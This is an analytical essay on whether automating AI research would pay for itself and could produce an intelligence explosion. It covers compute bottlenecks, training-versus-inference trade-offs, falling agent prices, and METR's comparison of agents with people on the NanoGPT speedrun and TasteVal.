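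A series of ever larger modern models seems to get 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no efficiency growth when measured against an ordinary transformer. This supports the earlier objection that estimates of r attribute gains from growing compute to researchers.

The history of those two changes offers some support to both sides. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. It was wrong partly because their experiments were small. At the scales they tested, it gives similar results to the better rule, which researchers published only in 2022. The transformer, however, was already well ahead of the LSTM in the small runs. Researchers relying on those runs would have greatly underestimated its value, but they would still have chosen the right design, and knowing which design is better is often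 enough to decide what to test next.

The factor of 352 is uncertain. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the extrapolation a lot. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only the main training stage.

Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Automating the search doesn't remove the need for that compute. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically tests research ideas written by AI models. One of its limitations is that the best ideas at small scale may not help at larger scale.

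### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson, writing for Forethought, takes the compute objection seriously but expects σ to be higher in AI research than in most of the economy. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, including a well-known estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Values in that range would limit the speed-up in software progress to a factor of between 2 and 100. Davidson points out that the ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold in such studies, while automation could multiply research labor by a thousand or more. The studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, not the effect of smarter or faster ones. These are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but most of them don't establish the right value.

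Davidson's main argument for a higher value is that agents could get much more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments, choosing and designing them better, and stopping them early. For example, suppose nine out of ten experiments fail, and agents can recognize a failure after a fifth of the run. Ten experiments then use as much compute as 2.8 full runs, so the company can run 3.6 times as many. This gain is valuable but can't be repeated indefinitely, because stopping failures early can save at most the compute they would have used. Early stopping could also discard ideas that only work at large scale.

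Extrapolation from small runs has more potential. If agents learned to predict large-scale results from runs a tenth of the size that people need, the company could do ten times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. Agents would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to affect that, but a single tenfold improvement would probably be plenty for the automation to pay for itself.

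Davidson also argues that near-frontier experiments can't be essential to algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade. Yet progress doesn't seem to have slowed. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument. If larger training runs make old discoveries more valuable, measured efficiency could keep rising for years even as new discoveries became rarer.

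Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. These judgments are based on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what they could do with unlimited labor, not on measurement. Davidson says values in this range give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But after a thousandfold increase in labor, the formula already gives a pace of 32 at σ = 1 and only 10 at σ = 0.83. This difference matters a lot for an explosion, though either pace should be enough to repay the training cost. Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

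### What AI researchers expect

Some of the evidence for a high ceiling comes from five researchers whose guesses Forethought used in its simulation. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives their individual answers. When they imagined the simulation's workforce of fast AI copies, most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. The last two columns show how much faster they thought the experimental part of a project would go.

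| Researcher | AI progress with the copies | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | under 2 times | over 1.5 times |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in under 4 months | 2–5 times | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 1.1–1.15 times | 1.15–1.2 times |

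The two researchers who expected little from better and smaller experiments thought progress would be 1.5 and 3 times as fast, while the two who expected a lot thought 10 and 20 times. So the researchers disagree largely about how wasteful today's experiments are. One said that competent researchers already choose experiments close to optimally. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that the copies might find more of them.

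They agreed more about where the gains would come from. In small experiments, the coding time usually costs more than the compute, so cheap labor would help a great deal. Large experiments have fewer bugs left to fix, because researchers first try them at a smaller scale. One researcher warned that some techniques don't work at all in small models. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers helps GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2.

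The five researchers' average guess (tenfold for software alone) corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's range, if labor increases 900-fold and γ is one half. But the interviewer assumed that the company had extra chips to run the copies, so the guesses leave out the effect of taking chips from experiments. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before anyone had much experience with capable research agents. Forethought found the researchers through its professional contacts and says their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

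One of the researchers expected companies to have some of their agents earn money to buy more chips. Compute would then grow along with labor, although building data centers takes much longer than copying software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Still, six years is a long time for a company to wait to recover the cost of one model.

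### Training runs and other delays

Even with unlimited chips, some steps in research have to wait for others. Suppose a developer releases a new frontier model every 15 months, after 12 months of research and a three-month training run. If automation makes the research ten times as fast and the training run stays the same, the cycle takes 4.2 months, so models arrive about 3.6 times as often. With infinitely fast research, they would still arrive only five times as often. If all the returns have to come from a newly trained model, the payback time can't be less than three months, as it was in the earlier example with a speed-up of 3.

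A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. A sixth doubling lets the company train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. Doubling the pace of progress then takes six efficiency doublings instead of five, a delay of only 20%.

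This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take 100 days, the delay is much longer. In a simple spreadsheet model, the explosion takes 16 months instead of five. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter by then, or companies can make large improvements without retraining. Retraining could add further delay if companies can't spread a run across enough chips to finish it sooner.

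*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) disputes the assumption in standard growth models that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment. Its counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Similarly, more chips let a company run more AI experiments at the same time, but they don't shorten a chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the last.

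Researchers also have to divide the work and combine their results. Agents should be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and immediately share code and experiment logs. But the copies also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly technology raises the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If this limit rises as fast as the workforce, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep increasing. Nobody has measured which of these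 cases applies to AI research.

Ord argues that progress can't become infinite if every round of improvement takes some minimum time. He thinks the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over research, settle at a faster exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some limit. For example, if capability doubles in every round and automation cuts the round from a year to three months, capability grows 16-fold a year instead of twofold. The speed-up stays at 4, which is more than enough for payback.

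These intervals vary enormously. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better main training run takes months, but an agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the model changes. He suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

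The best reply to the argument from training time is that many improvements don't need a new model. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that fine-tuning takes a small fraction of a company's compute and is limited more by talent than by chips, so abundant AI labor should help with it.

Such gains can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute for the main training run. The switch also made the models considerably more expensive to run, which offsets some of the benefit. Automated research could therefore start earning money well before the next full training run is finished. It is less clear how long a company could continue this way without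 training a new model, and Ord's doubts about short loops apply here too.

### Measuring the bottleneck directly

Better experiments could resolve more of this uncertainty than further analysis of old company data. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much software progress they make. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements as the others, σ would probably be high. Random assignment matters because companies tend to give more compute to their best researchers and most promising projects, which makes ordinary comparisons misleading.

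They also suggest testing algorithms at increasing scales to see how often those that do best in small runs also do best in large ones. Other experiments would separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms. If most software progress has come from data, they would consider an explosion less likely.

Trammell proposes a similar test for parallel work. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work, and researchers could check whether better coordination tools raise that size. Varying the agents' compute budgets as well would give a direct estimate of σ, at least for small models. Checking whether the result holds for frontier models would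 take a training run at that scale, which only a handful of companies can afford.

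## The case that the first capable systems will be too expensive to use widely

A company can often get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer, having it attempt the same problem many times, or setting a team of agents to work on it. These methods all take extra compute to run, so a company may reach a new capability well before it can afford to use it much. In an early example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles (figure cited in *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

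In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the same could happen with the first human-level systems. If developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs, such systems might well cost much less than human labor from the first day, and the profits would pay for chips to run more copies. But each tenfold increase in the compute used to run a system can make it up to ten times as expensive to use. Ord therefore thinks human-level AI could, for a time, cost more than the people it could replace.

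The same chips would also run fewer copies, so the workforce of millions that Chan and colleagues estimate would shrink in proportion. Ord thinks one benefit is that policymakers and safety researchers could examine such systems before they are cheap enough to transform much.

In the break-even example, if running costs were $5 billion a year instead of $1 billion, there would be no surplus even at a speed-up of 2.

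Repeated attempts can quickly raise the cost of using an agent. Suppose an agent solves a kind of problem once in every ten tries. It needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success, at 22 times the cost of a single try. A company using the agent also has to recognize the successful try. That is easy if the task is to make a program faster, because the company can time the result. If the task is to find a better training method, checking each candidate may take an experiment that costs more than the agent did.

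### The hourly cost of an agent

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but METR tries to find the best performance a model can reach, whatever it costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord divides the cost of completing a task at the model's time horizon by the length of the horizon, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a person's wage. If the horizon and the cost both triple in a year, the hourly rate stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the rate rises, and the best agents become less competitive with people even as they improve.

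Ord reads the rates off a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending. Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly rate is lowest. Beyond that point, the rate rises as tasks get longer, until extra spending adds almost nothing to the time horizon.

| | Hourly rate on shorter tasks | Hourly rate on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of its plateau) |
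| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about $120 |

At these rates the agent still fails half the time. Ord considers this "moderate evidence" that hourly rates are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use of agents will lag further behind METR's trend over time.

The evidence seems weaker than that. Ord points out that the chart covers few models and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates based on o1, an older model, so the true rates could be several times lower. The method also tends to overstate costs. A time horizon summarizes results on tasks of many lengths, so a bigger budget can raise it by letting the model finish tasks much longer than the horizon. Suppose two-hour tasks cost $10 and eight-hour tasks cost $80, and the model reaches a two-hour horizon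 only if its budget covers some eight-hour tasks. Ord's method divides $80 by two hours to get $40 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost only $5 an hour.

The rise in cost near a model's limit is more believable than the rates themselves. *Agent economics* contains a back-of-the-envelope model in which this rise makes long tasks unaffordable. It uses an earlier idea of Ord's, that an agent's reliability has a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through a task of length T, it has a 25% chance at 2T and a 12.5% chance at 3T. For a task of length t, the expected cost of one success is then

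c × t × 2^(t/T)

where c is the agent's hourly rate. A person's cost is just h × t, so the agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than T × log₂(h/c).

If an agent has a half-life of two hours and costs a tenth of a person's hourly rate, it is better value than the person for tasks of up to 6.6 hours. Cutting its price by another factor of ten only raises the limit to 13.3 hours, and no plausible price cut would make it better value for a month-long project. On this view, waiting for lower prices doesn't help much, and the developer needs more reliable agents.

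This assumes that the agent has to start over after every failure. Suppose it instead works in two-hour stages, and a test shows whether each stage succeeded. Each stage takes two tries on average, so a project of any length costs only twice as much as a flawless run. Long projects are affordable if intermediate results are cheap to check. Much of the coding in AI research can be checked cheaply, but choices about which ideas to pursue usually can't.

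### Training more or paying at each use

High running costs are partly a choice, because developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model. One way is to train a smaller model on more data, which makes training less efficient but each later use cheaper. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much compute several such techniques can shift between training and running without changing performance.

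| Situation | Training compute | Running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times less | 10–100 times more |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | about 100 times less | 100–1,000 times more |
| Tasks where many attempts are possible and checking is cheap | 1,000–10,000 times less | 100,000–1,000,000 times more |
| Most tasks, in the other direction | 10–100 times more | at least 10 times less |

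GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. So a company willing to pay for the extra running compute could, on some tasks, get next-generation performance from a current model. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to offer the public cheap versions of their models and keep more expensive, more capable versions for small-scale use, including their own AI research. The first automated researcher might well be one of these expensive versions.

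These estimates predate reasoning models, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides a rough check. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. That fits the first row of the table. But a model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, so each token takes less compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute for one token grows with the square root of training compute, so running compute would rise only about 4.5-fold. Making up for less training may therefore take less running compute than they estimated, at least for questions like these.

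Erdil, in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, works out how a developer should divide its compute between training a model and running it. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for running, and ten times the training compute would let it do the same work with a tenth of the running compute. It could then use 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. When increasing training compute by some factor reduces running compute by the same factor, an even split uses the least compute overall.

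More generally, suppose a developer can save β factors of ten in training compute by using α more factors of ten in running compute. If it currently uses T for training and I for running, moving a distance t along this exchange changes the total to

T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

The current split minimizes total compute if the derivative of the total is zero at t = 0. This gives αI = βT, so training should get a share of α/(α + β). If ten times the training saves 99% of the running compute (β = 1, α = 2), two thirds of the compute should go to training. One side should get ten times as much as the other only if α and β differ by a factor of about ten, which is far from the measured values.

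Erdil notes that the rule fails once developers have exhausted the known ways to reduce the compute needed to run a model. The rule also assumes that developers know in advance how much people will use the model. Anthropic's 2025 budget seems to be split fairly evenly between R&D compute and serving customers, but most of the R&D compute probably went to experiments, so the match with the rule may be a coincidence.

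The rule suggests that a very expensive automated researcher wouldn't stay expensive if its developer wanted to use it widely. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each day of work by an agent that matches a researcher costs $15,000. A million such days would cost $15 billion. With a one-for-one exchange, the developer should spend about $3.9 billion on training, which cuts the price of a researcher-day to $3,900 and the total bill from $16 billion to $7.7 billion. If it only wanted 1,000 researcher-days, running the agent would cost $15 million, and a bigger training run would cost more than it saved. High running costs therefore make sense for early, small-scale use. The developer can also pay for extra running compute today, whereas a bigger training run takes months.

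Large developers can also get each unit of work at a lower cost. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* compares two ways of doubling the output of AI systems, which are running twice as many copies and training with twice as much compute so that each unit of running compute produces more. Doing both would double the total compute and roughly quadruple the output, roughly halving the cost of each unit of work. These savings are limited, because extra training compute can substitute for running compute over a few factors of ten at most.

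The exchange rate may be worse for reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Denain, examines another of Ord's arguments, which relies on two charts OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to run o1 raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match a hundredfold increase in running compute. By Erdil's rule, a developer at that exchange rate should use a third of its compute to train models and two thirds to run them.

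Denain is right that two charts with few points and no numbers on the compute axis are weak evidence. Better training methods have also made reinforcement learning more efficient since o1. But Denain accepts Ord's main point, that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Training this way may produce a more capable model that is also more expensive to run, so more training doesn't always make an agent cheaper.

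### How fast prices fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) and covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. For example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents.

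The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If automated research follows this pattern, its most expensive period would also be its shortest. But Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competition removes it. If so, some of the early decline is a shrinking profit margin, which doesn't reduce costs for a developer running its own model.

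Gundlach and colleagues find a slower decline in cost, of five- to tenfold a year, among the models that offer the best performance for their price. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Earlier estimates of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year used the price per token, so they did not account for newer models generating many more tokens.

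They also looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of better technology from that of thinner profit margins. Anyone can download and run these models, so providers can't charge much more than the chips cost. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. For a developer that runs its own models on chips it already has, three is probably a better guide than 13.

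It's hard to say how well any of these rates applies to research. Denain's example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is closer to research than most benchmarks. Reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. But even FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, and nobody has measured how fast the price of a month-long research project falls.

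### Starting early or waiting

Suppose an agent costs c₀ for each researcher-day, a person of equal skill costs h, and the agent's price falls f-fold a year. After t years the agent costs c₀ / f^t, so it reaches parity after

t = ln(c₀/h) / ln(f)

The table uses invented values of c₀ = $15,000 and h = $1,200 and assumes 250 workdays a year. It shows how long parity takes, and how much more than a person's wage a company would spend by then if it used one agent every workday from the start.

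| Yearly fall in price | Time to parity | Extra cost per agent until parity |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.3 years | $2.5 million |
| 5-fold | 1.6 years | $1.7 million |
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | $1.2 million |
| 13-fold | 1.0 years | $1.0 million |

The starting price has little effect on the time to parity. If the agent cost $150,000 a day instead and its price fell tenfold each year, parity would take one more year. Most of the extra cost comes early, so at the same rate of decline, a company that waited six months would avoid more than 80% of it.

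But if the company can't hire enough good researchers at $1,200 a day, or if agents can do something that more people can't, it should start using agents as soon as a day of their work is worth more than it costs, even if that is before parity with wages. Suppose 1,000 agents would give the company a speed-up of 1.3, and a year of progress at the old pace is worth $5 billion, as in the break-even example. The agents then add $1.5 billion a year, or $6,000 for each researcher-day. The price falls from $15,000 to $6,000 in five months if it drops tenfold a year and in ten months if it drops threefold, so the company should start long before parity. With a speed-up of 2, a researcher-day is worth $20,000 and the company should start immediately.

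These are averages, and some research tasks are worth far more than others. A company has to pay the full cost of training a model, but it can buy the compute to run it a little at a time. It could use a $15,000 agent to debug a failing training run that costs millions of dollars a day, leave routine coding to cheaper models, and use the agent more widely as its price falls. A high starting price therefore delays wide use more than it delays the first profitable use. But a few agents may produce too little progress to cover the cost of training the model.

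Waiting also depends on someone else making the agents cheaper. A company that is behind can save a good deal of money by relying on the leaders to do that. The leader has to find many of the improvements itself, including those its expensive agents might have found.

### What a developer pays

Developers don't pay list prices for their own models. If a price of $15,000 included a 60% margin, the developer's own cost would be $6,000. If that cost fell tenfold each year, it would reach parity in about eight months instead of 13. This argument is weaker when chips are scarce, because a developer that could have sold the same computing time for $15,000 gives up that revenue by using it for research.

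Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a quicker way to lower the price. Suppose a company pays $15,000 each for 10,000 high-quality research solutions, or $150 million in total, and uses them to train a smaller model that works for $1,000 a day. If the company needs 100,000 researcher-days a year, the smaller model saves it $1.4 billion a year compared with running the original agent at $15,000 a day. So the expensive system can be worth running even if it does little research itself.

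Ord describes a more ambitious version called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer spends heavily on running a model to get better answers than it normally gives, trains the next model to produce those answers cheaply, and repeats the process with the new model. The developer then pays for the extra compute once, during training, instead of each time the model is used. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, and thinks this approach could shorten the time to very capable AI.

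Denain warns, though, that distilled models seem more brittle, do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and, below a certain size, may lose general ability as agents. These problems are all more serious in research than in a chatbot, because an agent working on a long project has many chances to encounter something its training didn't cover.

### The newest model stays expensive

Falling prices only help a company that is content with the same level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, a science exam, performance improves only about half as fast if spending stays constant. Rising spending explains much less of the progress on mathematics and software engineering. This is encouraging for automated research, which resembles those fields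 more than a science exam.

If a company always uses the newest model for its research, it keeps paying launch prices, and the cost of its agents may never fall. The agents may still be a good investment, since the company could keep last year's agents for less and presumably upgrades because it expects the better results to be worth the money. A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* interprets OpenAI's public position to be that costs grow exponentially, but so does the value of what they buy. That may be true of the industry as a whole but not of a particular company, which may have to upgrade just to keep up with its rivals.

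Newer models take on bigger tasks, so a higher cost per task also doesn't show that work is getting more expensive. If the cost triples and the task would take a person three times as long, the agent still costs the same per hour of human work. Benchmarks with a fixed set of questions can't show this, so it would be useful to have the hourly rates that Ord tried to calculate, based on better data.

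Very large AI workforces are unlikely to run on the best models at first. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion AI agents, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. However, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026).

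The expensive period could therefore be short, even if the first systems cost far more than people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Growth like that would soon make up for a high starting price, although it includes gains from new chips, which cost money. With price declines alone, an agent that starts at 100 times the cost of a person would match that cost in two years if its price fell tenfold a year. It would take a little over four years at the threefold yearly decline that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. In four years, newer models could replace the first system several times before it became cheap enough to use widely.

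## Whether AI agents buy research progress more cheaply than people

A company can learn more by comparing the improvements that agents and people make with the same budget, including wages, tokens and chips, than by comparing their hourly prices. An agent that is cheap by the hour can still be an expensive way to do research if it finds little or spends a lot on experiments.

In July 2026, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, proposed comparing agents and people using a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Suppose an agent can make a program 2% faster for $1,000 and 3% faster for $10,000, while a person can make it 1% faster for $1,000 and 10% faster for $10,000. The horizon is then between $1,000 and $10,000. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

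### The cost of a 1% improvement by people

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Everyone must reach the same accuracy on the same web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, but may change almost anything else about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

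The speedrun is tiny compared with frontier training, but it has produced at least one idea that many developers have since adopted, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

To find out how long people take to make progress, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. The contributors estimated that six of these records took 5 to 40 hours each, about 140 hours in total. Together, the six made training 9.8% faster, which is about 14 hours of work for each 1%. The contributors spent most of the time on ideas that failed. One record, which made training 0.7% faster, took about 20 hours of looking for an idea and only a few hours of tuning it.

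METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind the records and estimate the effort. Its estimates came to 10 hours for each 1%, but its total for the six records from the interviews was 37% too low. In one case the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experimenting, and the model estimated about seven, probably because the final change to the code was small. Correcting for the 37% underestimate gives about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, the pay of a junior AI researcher on $300,000 a year, 16 hours costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

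The $2,500 estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the correction alone runs from about $1,600 to $3,900. METR left out around 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also left out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. The true cost is therefore probably higher, which would make agents look better by comparison.

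Surprisingly, each 1% took about the same effort when training took three minutes as when it took one and a half, even though the easy ideas were running out. In Jones's equation this corresponds to a β of about zero, although METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. Progress had been much cheaper at the beginning, at about $200 for each 1%, but contributors were then mostly importing techniques others had already developed.

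### The agents' results

METR then had six models work on the speedrun without human help, starting from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, and the agent had 32 H100s throughout. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the spending in most runs. By contrast, the two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

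Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvements, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300.

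Even the best model, Opus 4.8, cost 2.7 times as much as people when it used its whole $10,000 budget, since its 1.5% would cost about $3,750 at the human rate. METR attributes part of this to its own setup, which encouraged the agents to run many experiments, but it doesn't think a more economical setup would change the horizon dramatically.

Some of the improvements also aren't worth keeping. The speedrun's maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but these account for only about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5. The maintainer was most impressed by GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, the kind of change that people often contribute. One rejected idea was too closely fitted to the target accuracy, because it stopped updating part of the model once the model had almost reached that target. Much of the rest was "fiddling with knobs".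 GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings.

A company wants methods that also help with other models, so the accepted share is the better guide to their value. By that measure, the improvements were worth about $2,250 and $1,250 at the human rate. They may be worth even less at a large scale, since the maintainer thought such tuning was less useful for other models.

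METR recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about how much people's progress costs, counting all verified gains, not just those the maintainer would accept.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

People overtake the agents almost immediately if human work is cheap. The horizon gets much longer if human work is expensive, but the agents don't achieve much more in that time. Opus 4.8 has made training 1.32% faster at a horizon of $3,300 and only 1.44% faster at $14,400. If including the missing hours of thinking doubled the human cost to $5,000, the horizon would be about $7,000, still less than the cost of a full run.

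All of these horizons are small compared with the human work on the speedrun, which METR values at about $250,000. METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the speedrun's progress. The test was somewhat harsh, because agents had already contributed to at least one earlier record, leaving fewer easy gains. METR also tried starting from a much older record but discarded the results, because the models had memorized improvements that people had made since.

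### Small budgets and large ones

METR explains the agents' early lead with an analogy to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, at a lower cost than a person, but a person can reach higher branches and keeps finding apples after the agent has run out. Running the agent again doesn't double the harvest, because the second run mostly reaches the same apples.

In this model, earlier human work on a problem doesn't affect how agents compare with people, but earlier work by agents does. A new AI model would therefore give a company a one-time gain on each of its existing problems. To keep profiting, the company would need better AI models or new problems.

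The horizon also exaggerates how much money an agent saves. A company that keeps paying an agent until it reaches the horizon saves nothing, because by then people would have achieved the same improvement with the same money. It should switch to people earlier, when another dollar buys the same improvement from either. METR calls the amount saved by that point the cost saving. If g(x) is the percentage improvement an agent finds for x dollars, and people charge h dollars for each 1%, then

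cost saving = the largest value of h × g(x) − x

Suppose h is $2,500 and the agent's improvement grows with the square root of spending, so that g(x) = 0.02√x. After spending $2,500, the agent has found a 1% improvement, the same as people would have found for that money, so the horizon is $2,500. But switching to people after spending $625 saves the most. By then the agent has found 0.5%, which would have cost $1,250 from people, so the saving is $625, a quarter of the horizon. If the agent instead found 1% for $100 and nothing afterwards, the horizon would still be $2,500, but the saving would be $2,400.

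The cost saving is the more useful number for judging payback. Saving a few hundred or a few thousand dollars on one problem is trivial compared with the cost of training a model, so an agent like this would have to find similar savings on a huge number of problems, or on problems where 1% is worth far more.

### New problems with a clear score

Agents look like a much better buy in *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose and interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research problems for the test, covering the kinds of work frontier developers do, such as selecting training text and fine-tuning models. The model being tested proposes experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

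Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts directed the same coding agent under the same limits, but designed experiments and interpreted results without AI help. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt.

They measure how efficiently a model uses experiment compute. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models they tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert paid $119 an hour. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100, the chip time cost at most $100 in either case, so nearly all of the difference was the expert's pay.

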